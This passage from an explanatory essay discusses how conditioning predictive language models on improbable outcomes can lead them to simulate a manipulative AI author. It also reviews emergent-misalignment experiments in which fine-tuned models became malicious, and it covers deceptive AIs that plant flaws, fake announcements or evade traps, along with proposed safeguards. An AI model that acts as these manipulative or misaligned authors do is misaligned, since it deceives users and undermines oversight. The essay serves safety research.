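A model can also infer an explanation for an unlikely condition that makes its output useless but not dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit either a serious book or an April Fools' joke. If the model predicts a joke, it will write one. The reader of Treutlein's post warned that a request for a forum post from 2030 may produce a present-day text with a false date. If a condition includes a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, the model may infer that the video comes from an animated film.

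The model may also infer that the condition is a prompt and extend the question instead of answering it. Prompts are difficult to disguise because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a genuine document from the future might contain the factors of a number that nobody can factor today. A user who fakes the document can't supply the right factors, and the model can detect wrong ones by multiplying them.

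Hubinger and colleagues prefer a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the condition were true. They find it plausible that training will produce one, but they are quite uncertain. Developers have a commercial reason to work on the problem, because users don't want a model that responds to a question with more questions.

A model can also detect its own writing, because each word it generates becomes part of the text it continues. If it then predicts what it would write itself, any continuation is correct. Developers have a reason to fix this too, but they have less reason to fix a closely related mistake, in which the model detects machine-written text and predicts what AIs in general, including dangerous ones, would write.

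Even the people in the predicted world might become suspicious. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates may notice that the questions are all about running one company and conclude that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear how he would react.

Some newer evidence suggests that models treat improbability as a sign that a text is not authentic. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model judged whether short news videos were genuine. It labelled a real construction accident as fake because a steel bar impaling somebody seemed highly improbable. Similar reasoning led it to correctly label a video of an asteroid hitting the moon as fake. If a condition describes an extraordinary success, a model could therefore plausibly infer a hoax instead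 of an AI author. Wrongly inferring a hoax wastes the user's time, but it is safer than wrongly inferring an AI author.

### Which year the model takes it to be

The date matters for risk as well as usefulness, because manipulative AIs are more likely to exist in some years than in others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model treats as the present in two ways. One is to ask the model for the current year. The other is to check which verb tense it predicts after a given year. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", while after "In 2045 there" it predicts "will" or "is". The model's implicit current year is the first for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones.

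In 13 models with no fine-tuning, this implicit year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. It also changed with the data. The OLMo 2 family of open models trains on one collection of documents and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Between the two stages, the smallest model's implicit year moved from 2021 to 2023, and simple counts of the verbs in those documents moved in the same direction.

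The year a model gives when asked comes from a later stage of training. Before fine-tuning, the same small model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely across ten wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

The researchers then tried to change the year. They trained a version of the model with a line at the start of each conversation that gave the current year, and later put other years in that line:

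| Year given in the prompt | Year the model states | Year its verbs imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

Across the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time and the implicit year 1.7% of the time. The implicit year always fell between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning the model on conversations with every year shifted by 200 also changed only the stated year. Editing the network's weights could move the implicit year to within six years of the target, but then the stated year hardly changed.

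This fits the worry that typing a date into a prompt makes a model predict a present-day text with a different date on it. The model gives the year as 2058 but uses verb tenses that fit the 2020s. However, verb tense is a narrow measure, and the year was given to an assistant in a prompt rather than to a model as part of an article with a date and a source.

Larger models may do better, but size alone doesn't determine the result. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the implicit year matched the prompt for 53% of the target years in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but for only 1% in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

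Models also respond differently to questions about events after their training data ends. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of notable events around the world, found that models were less accurate on events from 2023 to 2025 and that most of them more often refused to answer. In *RealFactBench* (2025), models were much less accurate at checking claims from 2024 onward than older ones.

However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data can run a few months past the cutoff date its developer gives. It describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), telling a model to forget what happened after a certain date also doesn't reproduce the answers of a model that never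 learned about those events.

### How well models forecast

If a model does predict the future, its forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

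*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects 2024 results on the ForecastBench question set. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when given the crowd's forecast. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was indistinguishable from superforecasters' accuracy.

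A model without such a system around it can do much worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. According to the paper, superforecasters typically score between 0.15 and 0.20 on similar questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which reviews several studies from 2025, concludes that larger models and special training had narrowed but not closed the gap with superforecasters.

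Calibration matters more here than the overall score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In the prediction-market test, the models were much worse calibrated than superforecasters usually are, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes them as systematically overconfident.

In the previous section's calculation, the chance of a natural world was 91% when the condition had a probability of one in 100, and 50% when it had a probability of one in 1,000. If a model is overconfident that people will fail, and gives them one chance in 1,000 when they really have one in 100, it will predict a manipulative AI far more often than it should. It may also underestimate the chance that manipulative AIs exist. If both estimates are ten times too low, the errors cancel and the chance of a natural world is still 91%.

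We can't use forecasting tests to identify which of these errors a model makes. Most of their questions are about ordinary events, and they ask for a stated probability. Conditioning relies instead on the probabilities the model uses when it predicts text. The experiments on the current year show that the year a model states and the year its predictions imply can differ by decades.

### Recognising an AI author

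The evidence on whether models recognise machine-written text is mixed. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), researchers gave a small chat model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The chat model could tell its own writing from human writing in three of four collections, but the base model, which had only learned to predict text, could not.

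The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the chat model that corresponds to claiming authorship. By strengthening or reversing this pattern, they could make the model claim or deny that it had written a given text, whoever the real author was. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists other studies from the same period in which chat models recognised their own output.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 500 words and 100 shorter ones. Every model then read all the texts and picked the author of each from a list of the ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They also did a simpler task, saying whether they had written each text themselves. On the longer texts they averaged 72% accuracy,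 below the 90% they would have got by always answering no.

When the models guessed who wrote the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named models from the GPT and Claude families, which had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families, which they described as the most advanced. They used quality as evidence about the author, much as someone might infer from a strong chess game that a machine played it. But every candidate was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that good writing leads a model to infer an AI author rather than a human one.

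GPT-5 mistakenly ruled itself out as a possible author on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model whose training data end before an AI appears can overlook that AI when inferring who wrote a text, even when the model is that AI. For a while, this would make a model underestimate how much of the newest text is AI-written.

The difference between the base model and the chat model also matters for simulation risk, because the argument for that risk is about predictors. If only fine-tuned models recognise machine-written text, GPT-3.5's "AI writer" may have come from fine-tuning. But a base model might still use clues that an article is machine-written, and continue it in a machine's style, even if it can't correctly answer a question about who wrote it.

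### Bad examples and the author they imply

Fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence that models infer a kind of author. In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. This training also made the model give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

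In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they produced 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

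The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and others in which fairly small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate from its original training data. Some of them are malicious, and bad advice is more probable from a malicious character than from a helpful one. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens the malicious characters, along with everything else they tend to say. This is conditioning on an author, which we can illustrate with invented numbers:

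| Author | Share at the start | Chance of a flawed answer | Share after one flawed answer | Share after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 98% | 2% | 75% | almost 0% |
| Careless amateur | 1.9% | 30% | 22% | 7% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 90% | 3% | 93% |

One flawed answer makes carelessness more likely, but after five in a row the saboteur is the most likely author, despite being the least likely at the start. If only a quarter of a long series of answers were flawed, the careless amateur would fit best.

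The results of experiments with mixed data partly fit this simple explanation. For code, a training set with 75% insecure answers was needed to cause mild misalignment. But for subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough, which fits only if careless people give that kind of advice less often than malicious people do.

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many simpler patterns, to find which of about two million patterns had grown stronger during the bad training. The pattern that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them less misaligned. The pattern grew stronger even when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the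 models still passed every test for misalignment.

Several other patterns were related to sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong answers, such as advice never to see a doctor, had more activity in a pattern for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong answers. So the models seem to infer that someone who makes blatant errors is joking and that someone who makes plausible ones is more sinister, roughly as a human reader would.

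Another language model had written the bad answers on instructions to be wrong, so they may have carried hidden traces of their source. To test whether such traces caused the misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for wrong answers. It still became misaligned, though the only information it received was a score. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

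### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

The same results might come from a general change in the network that spreads to similar questions, without any inference about an author. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies across questions. The model's activity on a question before the bad training partly predicted whether that question would later get a bad answer. The training also changed the network's activity in similar ways on the training questions and the test questions.

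These findings are compatible with personas, because a question that already suggests a dubious character would also be the first to get a bad answer. They also show that the starting model matters as much as the evidence in the training data, as we would expect if the model is updating a prior.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misaligned answers were more common when a question more closely resembled the training data. For example, GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question came with a code template than when it came alone. The models may have learned that a malicious author writes the code and someone else answers the other questions, or they may have learned only a habit that coding contexts trigger.

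Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code could undo the misalignment from insecure code, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. If models infer an author from examples, good examples should change that inference. But *Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place and hide it until a certain context appears, so a test with ordinary questions would not reveal it.

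A single villainous author can't explain all the behaviour either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates misalignment into eight kinds of behaviour and shows that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can display different kinds. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of the models matched any one pattern in the network. If the models do infer an author, it is probably a mixture of several.

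These experiments matter for simulation risk because they make it much more plausible that a condition can change the author a model predicts, even when it doesn't mention one. They are weaker evidence about which author a model would infer from an unlikely success. The condition was a series of bad answers, and the characters that appeared were crooks and jokers familiar from fiction and the internet, not a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions in good work.

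### How AI authors became ordinary

When Hubinger and colleagues ran their tests, a model had little basis for predicting that an AI had produced a brilliant piece of research. That has changed quickly, for example in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

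For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics itself. Only six papers included a statement that no AI was used, and 85 had no statement either way, so the true share is probably higher. A model trained on these papers will learn that an AI had some part in many of them, though using AI for part of a proof is different from having an AI write the paper.

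AI has also produced some of the most impressive results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* quotes a mathematician who compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov. But Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a dispute over whether the system had drawn on the work of two mathematicians who were close to a similar result.

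On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026) reports four further machine checks, all without errors, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

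A predictor that has learned about these events should attribute the next proof of a famous conjecture to a machine, or to a person working with one, much as a predictor in 2022 would have attributed a superb chess game. Whether this raises the simulation risk depends on what the predictor learns about the machines. In the previous section's example, capable benign AIs had a prior probability of 1% and manipulative ones 0.1%, and a manipulative AI had written 16% of the texts that met the condition. If the prior probability of benign AIs rises to 50% and only that of human authors falls to make room, the manipulative share drops to 0.4%. If the prior probability of manipulative AIs also rises fiftyfold, to 5%, their share is about 17%.

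Correct proofs are some evidence for the more reassuring of these cases, because each is an extraordinary text in which an AI did what it claimed to do. But a computer can check a proof in Lean, so a manipulative AI would have little to gain from faking one. A predictor may reasonably treat AI authors as reliable in mathematics but remain uncertain about their plans for making AI safe, which nobody can check in the same way.

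A model can also take these results into account only if its training data cover them. A model whose data end in the summer of 2026 might treat a report of the proof as a hoax, as the video model did with the construction accident. Its successor a few months later might attribute the proof to an AI.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary how unlikely a success is and measure the probability a model then assigns to an AI author. In the closest study, by Bai and colleagues, models linked better writing with the AIs they treated as most advanced, but the study didn't include human authors as an option or vary the difficulty of the achievement.

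A fairly simple direct test would be to write a series of articles in the same style, reporting results that range from routine to unheard of, and end each with "This article was written by". Researchers could then measure how the probability that a model gives to a human author changes as the reported success becomes less likely. Testing both base and chat models would show whether fine-tuning produces the effect, and varying the articles' dates would show whether the model gives AI authors a higher probability in later years.

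Separating manipulative AIs from helpful ones would be harder, because a manipulative AI wouldn't label its work as manipulative. Researchers would have to let the model write the articles and look for errors that serve some purpose, which requires understanding the subject better than the model does.

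## Choosing conditions that make a human author likelier

Users who can't retrain a model can still choose what to ask it. Their choice affects two of the probabilities behind simulation risk: the chance that the predicted world stays natural until somebody writes the text, and the chance that people in a natural world meet the condition. Most proposed remedies raise one and lower the other.

### A near date

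The simplest remedy is to ask for text from the near future, which leaves less time for anyone to build a manipulative AI. But people also have less time to do the work, so if the request is as ambitious as a full alignment solution, a near date can instead raise the risk that such an AI wrote the text.

A near date therefore suits modest requests. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that imitates a single researcher, conditioned on the researcher having slept well and being in a good mood. Researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so the model could be more useful than the person it imitates. If one day in five is that good, and the model assigns a 99.9% probability to the world being natural, the simulation risk is only about 0.5%.

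### Events that halt AI progress

A user who needs a longer period can condition on something that stops people from building powerful AI during that time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international trade, a steep rise in the price of computing, or an AI winter (a period when interest and funding collapse). They also consider a nuclear war in which enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work. Conditioning on these events doesn't require anyone to want them, since they happen only in the predicted world.

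However, an AI that already exists could fake the news of a halt. Suppose a user asks for an alignment solution written twenty years from now. The model gives a 0.1% chance that a manipulative AI exists already, and a 5% chance in each later year that one arises. If no such AI interferes, people have a 10% chance of solving the problem in time. A manipulative AI always writes something that looks like a solution.

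Now the user adds a report that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, which cuts the yearly chance of a new AI from 5% to 0.1%. The result depends on how likely the model thinks such a disaster is:

| Chance of the disaster | Written by people | Written by an AI that arose later | Written by an AI that existed already |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster in the condition | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
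| 1 in 10 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | under 1% | 99% |

In the 1-in-100 row, the probability that people wrote the text is 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.001. This is about the same as the probability that a manipulative AI already exists. The disaster removes most of the later risk in every row, but each time it becomes ten times rarer, the existing AI becomes ten times as likely to be the author, relative to people. If the disaster's probability is below about one in 1,700, the user would do better to leave it out.

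The halt can also hurt the research. If it comes from a war that halves the researchers' chance of success, their share in the 1-in-100 row falls from 45% to 29%.

This depends on the probability the model assigns to the disaster, which may differ from the user's estimate. Hubinger and colleagues think users can avoid surprises about future events by first getting the model's probabilities for them. They expect this to be much harder when the condition describes a present that differs from the real one.

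### The broadest condition that works

The user in this example needs only a halt, whether or not the chip factories are destroyed. If there is a 1% chance that the factories are destroyed, and trade bans, price rises and a loss of interest bring the total chance of a halt to 20%, then conditioning on a halt from any cause raises human authors' share from 45% to 80%.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the broadest condition that is sufficient for the outcome. Details help people estimate how likely a scenario is during planning, but each detail included in the final condition makes that condition less probable. *Conditioning Generative Models* also recommends saying as little as possible, since the model will fill in the most probable details.

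A condition can be too broad, though. "Nobody has built a more powerful AI" is also true in a world where a manipulative AI has suppressed its rivals. The calculation above already assumes the worst case, in which an existing AI meets every condition. If the AI would otherwise have to guess what users will ask for, a broad condition is easier for it to meet.

Hindsight can help find conditions that aren't too unlikely. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives the example of researchers who chose one agenda over another for accidental reasons and later learned that the rejected one would have worked. A world in which they chose that agenda instead is only slightly different from ours. But the model's training data must stop before the choice.

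### Conditions that contradict the training data

Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000 requires a far stranger world. *Conditioning Generative Models* describes one where chips with more than 10,000 transistors have been controlled substances since 2000 and computers run only software that has been inspected and signed. A model trained on recent text has learned that none of this happened.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a model that has data up to 2022 and is conditioned on a nuclear war having taken place in 2020. The model might predict the consequences of such a war, but it might also infer that the text is fiction or that a deceptive AI has tampered with the past.

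Jermyn soon considered what could still be done if models couldn't stray so far from their data. Even if conditioned on the industrial revolution never having happened, such a model might predict aeroplanes because they appear so often in its training data. The result would be an improbable mixture of two histories, and nobody could say what else it would contain. Jermyn therefore restricted conditions to events after the training data ends.

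This rules out a ban that began in 2000, but a user can still reach a halt in stages. Jermyn starts with a mild condition, a US ban on exporting designs for AI chips, which would delay AI by a few years while companies built new factories. The user then looks for a likely path to a more lasting change, perhaps by predicting one month at a time. One possibility is a religion that values only the work of human hands and minds and turns people away from AI research.

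Jermyn stresses that the delay has to come first, because otherwise the most likely explanation for a sudden change in human values is an AI that arranged it. The order of events in the predicted world is what counts, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the user states the conditions in. The delay also doesn't guard against an AI that exists before the predicted history begins, and each further stage makes that AI a more likely explanation.

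A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* concluded that users should ask only about worlds that are reasonably probable given the present. If a future is very unlikely to follow from our present, more of its probability comes from worlds whose past differs from ours, and in some of those an AI has already taken over.

### Worlds with safer AIs

A user can try to make the predicted AIs benign rather than exclude them. For example, the user might condition on all the leading laboratories building AIs by a safer method, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. This changes the ratio of benign to manipulative AIs among those built later, but does not affect any AI that already exists.

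Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predicted world can have advantages that ours lacks, such as more cooperation between laboratories and more thorough testing. This is their reply to the objection that people who know a safe method could just use it. They also suggest conditioning on an announcement that some method works, with the method described only in outline.

How much an announcement of success helps depends on the probability the model already assigns to success. Suppose a laboratory announces success 90% of the time if its method works, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it doesn't. Given the announcement, a model that started at 50% will assign a 90% probability to the method working. A model that started at 1% will assign only about 8%, and will mostly predict a world in which the laboratory is wrong. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, if the model assigns no probability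 to the method working, it can only attribute the announcement to a mistake or manipulation.

They recommend this remedy mainly as a backstop, so that if a condition meant to exclude AIs fails, the AIs that remain are at least more likely to be safe. They don't think it can be relied on alone, because nobody knew well enough how to align powerful agents.

### Asking how to ask

One could also ask the model for research on how to condition models safely. Hubinger and colleagues think people are more likely to make progress on that than on the whole alignment problem, so the model is more likely to predict a human author. If people have a one in 20 chance of success instead of one in 1,000, and the model again assigns a 99.9% probability to the world being natural, the simulation risk falls from 50% to 2%.

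The user still has to trust the answer to this first question before using it to write the second. A manipulative answer could recommend a condition that a manipulative AI is ready to meet. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe way of conditioning exists. That would be useful to know, but by then a careful developer that had counted on this method might have wasted its lead over others. Hubinger and colleagues add that if people make more real progress on the question now, the model is more likely to predict further human progress, which makes asking safer.

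### Many short predictions in parallel

Some projects divide into parts that different people can work on at once. For these, a user can ask for many short predictions, all starting from the present, instead of one long one. This avoids predicting the distant future, where manipulative AIs are more likely.

Splitting a long prediction into short ones helps only if the risk rises over time. Suppose a project needs twenty years of work, which could come from one twenty-year prediction or twenty one-year predictions. If a manipulative AI has a 5% chance of arising each year, both approaches have a 36% chance of avoiding one, so dividing the work gains nothing. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.5 points a year, to 10% in the twentieth year, the long prediction has a 34% chance of avoiding one. The short predictions together have a 90% chance, because each covers only the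 first and safest year.

These figures treat the runs as independent. If each run has a probability p of being manipulative, the first manipulative run comes after 1/p runs on average, and Hubinger and colleagues give this number as a rough limit on how many runs to make. The limit is generous. At p = 1%, it allows 100 runs, which have a 63% chance of including at least one manipulative run. A user who wants to be 95% sure of avoiding manipulation can make only five runs. The total risk grows more slowly if the runs tend to be all natural or all manipulative, as an earlier section explained.

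Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has a 9% chance of being manipulative, the majority of three is manipulative only 2% of the time. But at least one of the three is manipulative 25% of the time, so voting helps only if a single manipulative answer does no harm. They worry that it could, because a model predicting a malign AI might try to hack the computers it runs on.

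In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes generating several versions of the textbook from slightly different histories and comparing them. This should expose obvious failures, such as a textbook from a world where the researchers were confused. It works less well against an AI that plants the same flaw in every version.

### Feeding results back in

Parallel predictions don't help with work in which each step depends on the last. A user could paste each result into the next prompt as existing research, but each addition makes the condition less likely, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

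The chances that the results appeared naturally multiply, while a manipulative AI that existed from the start could have produced them all. If each result has a one-in-ten chance of appearing naturally, the probability of a natural world becomes

n × 0.1ᵏ / (n × 0.1ᵏ + 1 − n)

after k results, where n is the model's prior for a natural world. With n at 99.9%, that is 99% after one result, 91% after two, 50% after three and 9% after four. Four separate predictions, each with a one-in-ten condition, would all be natural 96% of the time if they were independent.

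Jermyn notes that users may still read an answer and use it to choose their next question. The problem comes from telling the model that the answer is already part of the world. People can therefore keep some of the benefit of working in sequence by carrying ideas from one prediction to the next themselves.

Acting on a model's answers can cause the same problem more slowly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that each unusual action people take on its advice makes the real world look a little stranger, so a later model will assign a slightly higher probability to a hidden AI. They prefer a few actions with broad effects to many narrow ones.

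### How much time is worth how much risk

Whether any of these predictions is worth making depends on how much time people have. In an example from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect AI as capable as people in 25, with a standard deviation of five years for each. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, alignment has about an 8% chance of coming first.

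Research predictions that saved ten years would raise this chance to 50%, which would justify a simulation risk of up to 84%, assuming that a manipulative text ruins everything. Saving another ten years would raise the chance to 92% and justify a further risk of up to 46%. The next five years would raise it only to 98% and justify a further risk of just 6%. The same prediction can therefore be worth the risk for people who are far behind but not for people who have nearly caught up.

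### Asking for less

A user can also lower the risk by not asking for more than the model can produce. If a model can't write a full alignment solution, asking for one still makes an AI author more likely, with no benefit to the user. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "capability elicitation frontier" for the point where a request matches the best the model can do.

To find it, they suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, working down the list, and stopping when the results no longer improve. In the earlier calculation, going from a one-in-100 condition to a one-in-1,000 condition raised the simulation risk from 9% to 50%. If both produce equally good papers, the less likely condition adds risk without any benefit. A user who started with too demanding a request can relax it until quality begins to fall, but the first few outputs will be the most dangerous.

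The procedure relies on people being able to judge quality. If the model switches from predicting people to predicting a manipulative AI, the ratings may go up, which would give the user a reason to continue. A sudden improvement after a long plateau should therefore count as a warning.

Numerical targets make the procedure easier. A decision transformer takes an exact reward as its condition, whereas nobody knows how much rarer a "brilliant" paper is than a "very good" one in a model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues like this precision and compare the method to a quantilizer. They also warn that a user can just as easily enter a reward far above anything in the data, which makes decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning when used carelessly.

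### The human ceiling

Carefully chosen conditions can make a human author likelier only if people could produce the text. If no group of people could, the probability of a human author is zero, and the model can only predict that the text came from an AI or some kind of mistake. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect circumstances in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope careful conditioning can extend safe use from the level of a typical person up to this limit, and that the work done below it will be enough to align the next, more capable models.

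The ceiling depends on time as well as difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own and writing 13 million lines of Lean in the process. Mathematicians had been working together on such a proof since 2024. A predictor would have to attribute a proof finished in 11 days to an AI, but it could attribute the same proof to people if they had years to produce it.

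Predicting a human author can also make a model perform worse on problems that people can solve. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and the best way to divide a problem for a model may differ from how a person would divide it. A user could condition on a person with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model, but that description would itself suggest an AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the method's ability to compete with other methods.

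### Testing the predicted author

Conditions can also help identify which author the model is predicting. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines prompting a model with an introduction to Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", and getting good answers to research questions. Alice might be a helpful expert, an overconfident person who got lucky with the questions, or a deceptive AI. Adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems makes the overconfident person less likely, but a deceptive AI could prove them too.

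Jermyn proposes a trap to detect the deceptive AI. The user conditions on a world where an AI could easily seize power, such as one where the leaders of a desperate country have promised control of their weapons to any superhuman AI that helps destroy their enemy. The user then asks the model what other people in that world observe. If Alice has taken the offer, the user knows not to trust the original answers.

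An Alice that passes may still be dangerous. Jermyn admits that it could manipulate people only in ways too subtle to notice, or wait for some rare event. A commenter added that studying a predicted world for signs of subtle manipulation exposes the reader to the manipulation.

### Checking the output whoever wrote it

A different approach is to accept that a manipulative AI may be the author and use only outputs that a computer can check. This is meant to make a manipulative text harmless, though it doesn't change the simulation risk. Jermyn's interview with Alice includes a small version of this approach. An AI could fake reports that experts have confirmed Alice's proofs, so the user instead asks Alice to write out some of the proofs and runs them through a proof checker in the real world.

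In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this approach was unlikely to work because people knew how to verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. They added that any checking system would probably have weaknesses, especially if a person also read the output.

The first objection is now somewhat weaker. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. A computer can check all of the proofs, though no person could read the 180 million lines reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

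The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 places where test programs call the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the proofs concern whether a program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error.

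That property is easy to state because hardly any program is supposed to crash. For most other goals, someone has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the result must do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the world behind it, because a checked proof applies only to that specification and model. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

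A manipulative author could exploit anything the specification leaves out. For example, a file compression program could be proven never to crash and still hide a copy of each file where an attacker can find it. Users therefore need to write the specification themselves, or at least understand it completely.

Most plans have no such specification. To prove that a baker's plan will double sales, somebody would need a formal model of the town's customers, the rival shops and the price of flour, and the proof would be only as good as that model. A plan for aligning AI would need an exact definition of an AI that does what people intend, and finding one is a large part of the problem. A user can still demand proofs for the parts of a plan that consist of mathematics or software, and for those parts it no longer matters how unlikely the request is. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would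 be just as valid if a hostile AI had written it, as long as the checker works and the theorem is stated correctly.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a prediction of what happens after a developer releases a new AI might also be useful, even if readers don't much trust its author. They would never rely on a prediction that the world looks fine, since an AI that had taken over could fake it. But a prediction of ruin might persuade the developer to hold the system back. A manipulative author could also predict ruin to keep a good system off the market, but the immediate harm would be a delay.

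## Training predictors that discount AI authors and their own influence

However carefully a user words a condition, the result depends on the model's estimate of how common manipulative AIs are. A developer can change that estimate by choosing the model's training data. Training also matters for a second problem, which is that people may act on a prediction and so change whether it comes true. This problem remains even when the model predicts a human author.

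### Text from before capable AI

A developer could train a model only on text from before anybody could have built a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that how unlikely a condition can safely be then depends on how likely such an AI was at that time. In an earlier example, people met a condition one time in 10,000 and the model assigned a 0.1% chance to a manipulative AI existing, so the probability of a human author was 9%. If the model's data end in 2015 and it assigns such an AI a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of a human author rises to 99%.

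This works only for texts from around 2015. To predict a text from 2026, the same model has to account for the chance that somebody built a manipulative AI in the eleven years between. Even if that chance is only one in 10,000 per year, the probability of a human author falls back to about 8%. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model might infer from its own existence that somebody later built a powerful predictor, and then make all its predictions lead up to the building of that predictor.

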